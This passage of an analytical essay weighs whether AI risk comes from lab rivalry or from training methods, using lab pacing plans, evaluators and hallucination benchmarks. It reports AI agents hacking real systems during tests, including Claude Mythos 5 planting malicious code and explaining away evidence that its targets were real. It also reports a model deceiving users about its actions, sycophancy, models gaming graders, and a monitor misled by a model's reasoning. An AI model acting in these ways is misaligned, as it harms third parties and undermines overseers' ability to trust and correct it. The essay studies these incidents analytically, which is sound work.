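In September, Amodei (2026) gave his own plan the petition's title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason for the plan was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, could take over the internet. Both reasons are about the technology, but his plan is almost entirely about institutions.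 He also wrote that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make the risks worse.

He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed to one part of the plan, the outside evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have access like an employee's and work alongside the staff, as some bank supervisors do. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that they would be free to publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Amodei hoped the evaluators would let each lab verify that the others were keeping their commitments. He also suggested checkpoints that a model could pass only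 with evidence of specific safety properties, and limited antitrust exemptions so that companies could agree on such measures.

Other AI leaders responded quickly. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied only that "Dario is right." According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks.

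The labs have not fully kept the promise about evaluators. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators do not have everything an employee would, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. If so, competition is hindering the monitoring that was supposed to reduce its risks.

### Fourteen days or ninety

On 30 November, Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic itself would wait only 14 days, though it might extend the period later.

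Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Anthropic's rule would then delay extremely capable AI by at most 84 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would delay it by up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference. Either delay might be shorter, since researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

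The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is some of the best evidence for the rivalry account, because Anthropic chose both numbers for the same danger. It accepts a wait four to six times as long if its competitors must too. But recommending a law costs Anthropic nothing until a legislature passes it, while waiting costs money immediately. Even a company without rivals might therefore recommend more caution than it practised.

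Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

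Anthropic's prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors, alongside a warning that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to its competitors. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. Investment funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors like caution, but they at least didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster. Anthropic had also kept releasing products that could earn money soon. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

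### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that when one company shows a responsible practice is possible, he expects market-like forces to push the others to adopt it, which he calls a "race to the top." For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

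Anthropic's safety framework is the best example of one company's practices spreading to its competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Some competitors also began to block requests related to biological weapons in a similar way. The frameworks then influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, so some of the later ones probably owe more to government diplomacy than to Anthropic's example.

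A published framework is also fairly easy to copy. OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators is more impressive, because outsiders with real access can find embarrassing things. The decision came soon after Amodei's essay, as we would expect in a race to the top, although OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure people after the Hugging Face break-in.

Companies can copy weaker policies too. Williams and Freund worry that other labs will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to drop their own promises to pause, without adding anything to compensate.

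Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic has to build ever more capable models to set an example, because it has more influence when it leads, and this encourages everyone else to build them faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. He says the strategy also works from behind, though less powerfully, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to race for the lead. Faster progress might be justified if the safest lab's standards were good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are woefully inadequate.

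### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company under pressure always releases what it has. It fits a more careful version of the rivalry account, in which a lab with a comfortable lead can give up some of it for safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the same of a team that knows it is well ahead. But only Anthropic knows how long its lead was, and the estimate of how much it gave up comes from its chief executive.

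In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 20 September, a fault in its network settings gave a model in training limited access to the internet. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements slow its releases.

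Losing eleven days matters in an industry where a new model may lead for only a few months. But OpenAI stopped after its own containment had failed, when continuing could have damaged its systems and reputation. A purely selfish company might also have stopped, so the pauses are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if only outsiders were at risk.

At the end of September OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

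These faults would annoy customers, and Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business. That makes it a very good example of David Sacks's market account. OpenAI also gave up little, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and could keep training the same underlying model. Even so, OpenAI did not cut corners here, although Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was clearly ahead at the time and labs that are behind are supposed to be the most tempted to do so.

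Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic return the favour by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI or someone else caught up. That would have been a small test of whether rivals can slow down together without a formal agreement. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The informal truce did not happen, though Anthropic had never agreed to it.

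### A proposal for shared limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reports that the limits would rise over time, and that a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before going beyond each one. The suggested measure was perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

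Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at hard tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab could therefore stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous.

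Both companies say they want limits but have not agreed on what to measure. This is partly the same technical problem Anthropic had with its own thresholds, and goodwill alone won't solve it. An agreed measure might come from a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

### Telling reasons from excuses

A company that blames its rivals can keep building and earning while still appearing responsible. Nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without competitors, so their explanations alone are weak evidence. Their conduct is better evidence in cases where an honest company would act differently from one making excuses.

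A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals should welcome a law that applies to all of them. Williams and Freund complained in early 2026 that Anthropic was not pushing for regulation as hard as its own argument required. Amodei has since proposed federal legislation with audits, evaluators and a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law. A company that only wanted to shield itself would be unlikely to ask for those last two provisions. Such laws might still hurt smaller competitors more, as Sacks suspects. OpenAI has been less consistent. It has asked for shared limits but worked against proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

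Version 3.0 also leaves out precautions that would have put Anthropic at almost no disadvantage to its rivals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have delayed a model by much, and Anthropic could have made both without waiting for OpenAI, so competition is a poor explanation for leaving them out. A simpler explanation is that companies prefer to keep their options open, and they would probably do so even without rivals.

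## Whether AI misbehaviour comes from commercial incentives or from training methods

The behaviour of AI models is another kind of evidence, and companies can't adjust it as easily as the wording of a policy. Models have misbehaved in ways that help to sell them, such as flattering their users, and also in ways that no customer wants and no company profits from. Misbehaviour should be mostly of the first kind if commercial incentives cause it, and of both kinds if training methods do.

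### Training on approval

Schneier and Sanders listed sycophancy as a technological problem, although flattery may well help companies keep subscribers. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

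OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks its April update made the model more sycophantic. In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several things, including whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful separately, together weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check.

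Suppose, for example, that an honest answer gets 8 out of 10 on the main score and 4 from users, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. If the main score counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If each score counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training will push the model towards flattery even though nobody decided that it should.

OpenAI also had a chance to stop the update before release. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet no test before release measured it. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because a trial that measures what users like tends to favour flattery, for the same reason that the training did.

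OpenAI did not want a sycophantic model, and its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals were so different from the ones it wanted. He saw this as a failure of alignment, the kind of failure that proponents of the technology account would expect.

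A public health service that trained an advice line on patients' ratings would probably get some flattery too. It might collect the ratings for the same good reason OpenAI gives, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The profit motive explains the launch better than it explains the flattery, because OpenAI gave more weight to trial users' opinions than to testers' doubts. Even there it is only a partial explanation, since OpenAI quickly withdrew a version that those users had liked. Before the withdrawal, OpenAI also reduced much of the harm by changing the model's standing instructions, so engineers were able to do something about the fault.

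### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. Twenty people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini commented on both and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. In the first, they trained it to produce the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it, and discarded the other version. In the second, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. For each kind of writing, they trained on 1,024 items and tested on another 1,024.

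El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained original, so a win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference. With the second method, Llama won 55.9% of the time in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5% of the time, respectively.

GPT-4o checked all the messages for misbehaviour. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In another, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. The table shows how many messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the second method.

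| Misbehaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Misbehaviour rose in nine of these ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small. The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, where Qwen went from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 39.6%, or about four pitches. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama's sales gain came from the first training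 method and its rise in deception from the second. With the first method, deception rose by 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the same messages.

It is also doubtful that dishonesty won over the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, income and education, instead of by a short biography. Training raised the win rates about as much as before or more. Populism and misleading sales claims increased again, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. In the most striking case, Qwen's sales pitches, the second method raised the win rate with the first audience by half a percentage point while misleading claims rose by 40%. With the second audience, the win rate rose by almost 8 points while misleading claims rose by only 6%. If misleading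 claims persuaded customers, we would expect the win rate to rise more where those claims increased more.

The gains seem to carry over to real people. In El and Zou's test, people who compared pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. But they did not buy anything, so none of them could discover a false claim and return the product. El and Zou accept that real customers might punish invented claims.

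El and Zou blame competition for the misbehaviour, but their experiment can't separate the effect of competition from that of the wish to persuade. In training, each model's drafts competed only with each other. A monopolist or a propaganda ministry that wanted more persuasive messages could use the same procedure. The economic system matters because it creates so much demand for such messages, though companies sometimes refuse to meet it. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini in the same way through OpenAI's commercial service, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it concerned elections. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

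### Break-ins that no customer wanted

The security incidents of 2026 were different because nobody stood to gain from them. Labs regularly test how well their models can hack by asking them to find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during such a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, and later a fourth. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents.

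The Claude models involved were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected. In the worst of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public library of code that programmers around the world use, and 15 real systems installed it.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that everything was a simulation. According to a critic's list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress much the same and later retreated from that claim. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. The company said they had shown biased reasoning by explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness by carrying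 on with the task when doing so could cause harm.

Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted almost the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding hours of work, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could apparently interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often during a task that the evidence would have interrupted.

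The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but carried on in most reruns.

Human mistakes clearly contributed. TechSpot reports that Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security" and that a misunderstanding about the tests played a part. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. As is standard for tests of this kind, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Haste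 may also have contributed, since labs run these tests before releasing a model and their rivals release models often, but this is a guess.

In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model again took a series of unauthorised actions. The access was deliberate and the institute had nothing to sell, so these actions are hard to blame on a faulty set-up or a company in a hurry. This is fairly good evidence for the technology account. But a company had trained the model, so we can't infer from the incident whether a model trained by a public laboratory would have taken fewer such actions.

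Commercial demand may have influenced the training less directly. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Customers pay for agents that keep working on a hard problem for that long, and recklessness looks like the same persistence applied where it is inappropriate. Anthropic's search of its training data offers only limited support for this idea, because Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. Some examples of it appeared during reinforcement learning, but if training had been rewarding them directly, they should have become more common as training went on, and they did not.

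In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. All three models came from the same company in much the same market, so differences in training explain the improvement better than differences in incentives do. Anthropic suspects that additional alignment training helped. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so they might behave better in the real world, or just differently.

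### The reach of alignment training

Anthropic had strong reasons to prevent these incidents, but its checks before release did not predict them. One explanation is that alignment training often changes a model's behaviour only in situations like those it was trained on. In research from May 2026, Anthropic found that training a model on cases very similar to a blackmail test made it much less likely to resort to blackmail in that test, but did not improve its results in a separate, broader assessment.

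Other kinds of training carried over better. Documents about the principles Claude should follow and fiction about AIs that behave admirably both helped, although neither resembled the tests. Anthropic's best results came from teaching the model to explain why one action was better than another. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

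This limit would affect a public laboratory as much as a company, because it concerns how models learn. Commercial pressure could still make it worse. A lab that wants good test results before a release will be tempted to train its model on cases like those in the test. This is quick and improves the score, but it seems to be the kind of training that carries over least to other situations. A government ministry that had to report its results every year might do the same.

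Customers do not always get what they want from this training either. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing work that an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user meant. He reports that most feedback on the model was negative. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with. If commercial incentives were enough to fix faults that customers complain about, OpenAI would presumably have fixed this one before the release, though it may have judged that customers would tolerate the fault for the model's other abilities.

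Some researchers think alignment is going well. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from March 2026, describes one of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he expects current methods to be enough. He argues that models learn to understand human values from human writing, and that developers can fail many times and correct their mistakes. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

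The incidents that came to light a few months later partly support Garriga-Alonso, because people survived them and Anthropic's next models behaved better in the replication. But his argument depends on developers noticing their failures. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first search and didn't find it until August. One of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

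### Different companies, different rates of guessing

Comparing companies can help, because the leading labs sell similar products to similar customers and train their models in broadly similar ways. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%.

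The leading models' rates differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In the firm's other results from autumn 2026, the rates were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Guessing rates differ between companies in the same market and have changed within each company. Both facts count against the simple explanations that guessing is just a result of market incentives or an unavoidable property of language models, since either should produce similar rates across companies. A year earlier, the order was almost the reverse. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave rates of 88% for Google's model and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported 48% for Claude Opus 4.1.

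| Company | November 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 88% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| OpenAI | 81% (GPT-5.1) | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 48% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and it tested the Gemini 4 models at a lower effort setting than the other two. But these differences are unlikely to account for a fall from 88% to 4%. Much of Google's improvement also came before the test changed. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google's next model cut the rate by 38 percentage points.

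The form of ownership doesn't predict these results. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a safety mission, and its rate hardly changed. Google belongs to an ordinary company with shareholders, and it now has the lowest rate of the three. OpenAI's models became more restrained without losing knowledge. Its rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4 percentage points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

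Incentives may still explain why models guessed so much. Artificial Analysis argues that most tests rewarded right answers without penalising wrong ones, which encouraged labs to train models that attempt every question. On such tests, a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer adds nothing. The firm's own test subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.8 points on average. Guessing raises the average score on that test only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

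Better scoring may have changed what the labs aim for. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis's general ranking of models, the kind in which labs like to advertise a high place, gave 4% of its weight to not guessing and 8% to accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Guessing rates fell at Google and OpenAI after the new test appeared, but not at Anthropic. The falls could be a response to the test, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they were. The reward for not guessing is still small, since GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in the September ranking while guessing on about half of the questions it got wrong or could not answer.

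### Evidence that could separate the causes

Each explanation, taken alone, makes predictions that researchers could check.

| Behaviour | If only incentives were at fault | If only the technology were at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Models flatter only when their developers profit from approval | Models flatter whoever trains them and whatever they reward |
| Deceptive messages | Deception increases with the number of competitors | Any further training increases deception, even training for accuracy |
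| Break-ins during tests | Models break in only when a company could gain | Models break in under any developer, however it trains them |
| Guessing | Companies in one market have similar rates | Companies with similar methods have similar rates |

The predictions about guessing are wrong in both columns, and the break-ins clearly contradict the view that only incentives are at fault. Most of the other predictions are untested. El and Zou could fill one gap fairly cheaply by training a third group of models on the most accurate message instead of the most popular one. If false claims rose in that group too, the training process would be the likelier cause. If they rose only in the models trained to please an audience, the likelier cause would be the reward. A fourth group could compete against several rival models to test whether competition adds anything to the effect of rewarding persuasion.

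Testing how much profit contributes to sycophancy would require a public body and a company to train similar models on users' ratings and then decide separately whether to release them. If both models flattered users about equally, that would suggest the ratings were the cause. Commercial pressure would be a likelier explanation if only the company released its model after testers raised doubts. A similar test for break-ins would require a publicly owned lab with a model about as capable as Mythos 5, and no such lab exists.

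Company records could settle smaller questions sooner. Anthropic has given the evaluator METR access to its transcripts and allowed its employees to share confidential information about the four incidents with METR, so METR could ask the people who arranged the tests whether a release date had left them too little time to check the internet connection.

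## Whether the cause can be divided, and what that means for policy

Suppose METR learned from Anthropic's staff that a release date had left the staff too little time to check the internet connection. The break-ins would still have required a model that carried on despite signs that its targets were real. There may be no single answer to how much of the harm came from the hurry and how much from the model, even for someone who knew every fact about the case.

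The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), which criticised attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amount of mortar with the number of bricks tells us nothing about who contributed more.

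In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober described a case in which causes can be divided. Physicists can say whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because separate laws give the size of each force and the two forces add up. We could divide the risk of AI in the same way if institutions and technology each added a fixed amount to it, but not if the effect of each depends on the other, as with bricks and mortar in a wall.

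Lewontin thought it was often easier to find out which of two possible causes produced an effect than to measure how much each contributed. A doctor may be able to tell whether a disorder comes from one rare gene, for example. OpenAI could investigate whether adding users' clicks to its training made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but nobody could say what percentage of the sycophancy was due to capitalism.

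### A calculation with two factors

In the simplest formula for an AI race, from Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is how much each team minds losing to a rival, and μ is how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. We can let μ stand for the technology, and e and n for institutions. The table starts with five teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.

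| Change | Chance of disaster | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | None |
| Halve enmity (e = 0.5) | 60% | 20 points |
| Double the importance of ability (μ = 2) | 60% | 20 points |
| Do both | 20% | 60 points |

Separately, the two changes remove a total of 40 points, but together they remove 60. If a treaty halves enmity first and a new technique then doubles μ, the treaty seems to remove 20 points and the technique 40. If the technique comes first, it seems to remove 20 and the treaty 40. Averaging the two orders would credit each change with 30 points, but that equal split would be an accounting convention rather than a finding about AI.

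The starting point also matters. With two teams, the risk begins at 50%, and either change alone removes all of it. The separate effects then add up to 100 percentage points, although there were only 50 to remove.

These numbers only illustrate the problem, because nobody has measured e or μ for real AI labs. Technology and institutions are also hard to separate. Armstrong and colleagues suggest trying to raise even μ by directing research towards approaches in which teams gain little by taking risks, and governments and other funders would have to do much of the directing.

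The formula also leaves out the main worry of proponents of the technology account, that even a very careful team might not know how to make its AI safe. If complete care gave only a 50% chance of success instead of 100%, the teams would choose the same level of care as before, because the change would halve both what they gain by cutting corners and what they lose. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk would then be 90%.

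Solving the technical problem would then lower the risk by 10 points, to 80%. If someone had already halved enmity and doubled μ, the risk would be 60%, and the same solution would lower it by 40 points, to 20%. Alignment research is worth four times as much when rivalry is lower, because the winner is more likely to use it. On these assumptions, people have a good reason to support both alignment research and efforts to reduce rivalry, whether they blame the technology or the rivalry.

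### Rival measures of causal strength

Some philosophers have tried to define how much each cause contributed to an event. Northcott, for instance, agrees with Lewontin that the usual statistical method is unsuitable but proposes a better measure. But different measures can rank the same causes in opposite orders.

*How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forest fire that started when lightning struck a tree. By one measure, oxygen was more important than lightning, because no fire could have started without oxygen, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without lightning. By another measure, lightning was more important, because it was likely to start a fire, while forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

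No AI catastrophe could happen without capable AI, just as no fire could start without oxygen. People who blame rivalry think the race sets off the catastrophe, as lightning sets off a fire. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone even without a race. The badly posed question about percentages therefore hides a real disagreement about how often capable AI would lead to catastrophe if nobody were racing.

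Baron and colleagues argue that one event cannot be more of a cause than another, but they accept that some people deserve more blame than others. If two cars collide, we can blame a driver who was texting more than one who was watching the road, without working out how much of the crash each caused. Critics of AI companies can likewise hold the companies mainly responsible without claiming that capitalism accounts for 70% of the danger.

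They also think it plausible that some causes are stronger than others across a population, as when smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease in Britain than obesity. Researchers can compare thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers but have no similar collection of AI catastrophes.

### Which cause is easier to change

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences within a particular population. Lewontin pointed out that a trait could have a heritability of 100% and still respond to a simple change in the environment. Phenylketonuria, for example, is an inherited disorder that can severely damage a child's brain, but a special diet from birth prevents most of the damage. Lewontin's main complaint was that many people made the practical mistake of assuming that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change.

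The cause of a risk from AI also doesn't determine the best way to reduce it. Even if the danger came entirely from the technology, a law might be the cheapest way to reduce it. And if companies' pursuit of profit had caused a particular fault, an engineer might still be able to fix it in a week. For policy, it is more useful to ask how much each change would reduce the risk from its present level, and how much the change would cost. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ. They are more hopeful about enmity, which rivals could reduce by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

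The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. Experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Competition between developers or states scored 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. Concentration of power scored 3.47, a difference too small to matter. The experts therefore rated the main concern of the rivalry account as severe as that of the technology account. But competition was not among the five most common choices when the whole panel named its top three concerns.

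The estimated danger from competition falls a lot under pragmatic efforts, which could mean that the experts think competition is fairly easy to reduce. Saeri and colleagues mention two other explanations. Efforts may already be under way, or risks that start higher may have further to fall. The last explanation doesn't fit competition very well, because concentration of power started higher and fell less. But the starting estimates are uncertain, ranging from 12.0% to 21.6% for competition and from 12.1% to 24.8% for concentration of power.

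The survey did not ask which risks are easiest to reduce or what reducing them would cost. It also put races between companies and races between states in a single category, although an expert might have expected domestic regulation to restrain companies and had no idea how to restrain governments.

For most of the risks, experts assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that these two groups could fail together. Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, which tempts developers to press for weaker rules, and then neither group makes up for the other's failure.

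### Breaking up the labs or merging them

These accounts lead to opposite advice about how many labs there should be. Schneier and Sanders want governments to enforce antitrust law strongly because they worry about companies accumulating power. But in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with e = 1 and μ = 1, splitting two labs into four would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%, and they recommend encouraging teams to merge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation helps in some circumstances.

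Neither model includes the harm that a single lab could do with nobody to restrain it. Going by the experts' estimates, merging the labs could replace one danger with another at least as bad and perhaps harder to reduce.

Antitrust enforcement doesn't always create more racers. A regulator could stop a lab from locking customers into long contracts without adding another company at the frontier. But even milder measures can affect the race. Microsoft, which also develops its own models, owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. A regulator might want to end that stake to make the two companies compete harder, but the stake also means that Microsoft loses less if OpenAI wins, which amounts to a lower e.

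It might also be difficult to keep many labs at the frontier. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a RAND study that found signs that the market for general-purpose AI models is a natural monopoly, which one supplier can serve more cheaply than several can. Governments often regulate or own such monopolies, as they do with water companies. Doing the same with AI would avoid leaving a private company unchecked, but it would give much of the power to the government.

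### Agreements to slow down

Proponents of the rivalry account could ask all the labs to slow down together, without changing how many there are. American competition law makes this awkward. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without weighing their benefits. An agreement to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead compares four ways to arrange a pause.

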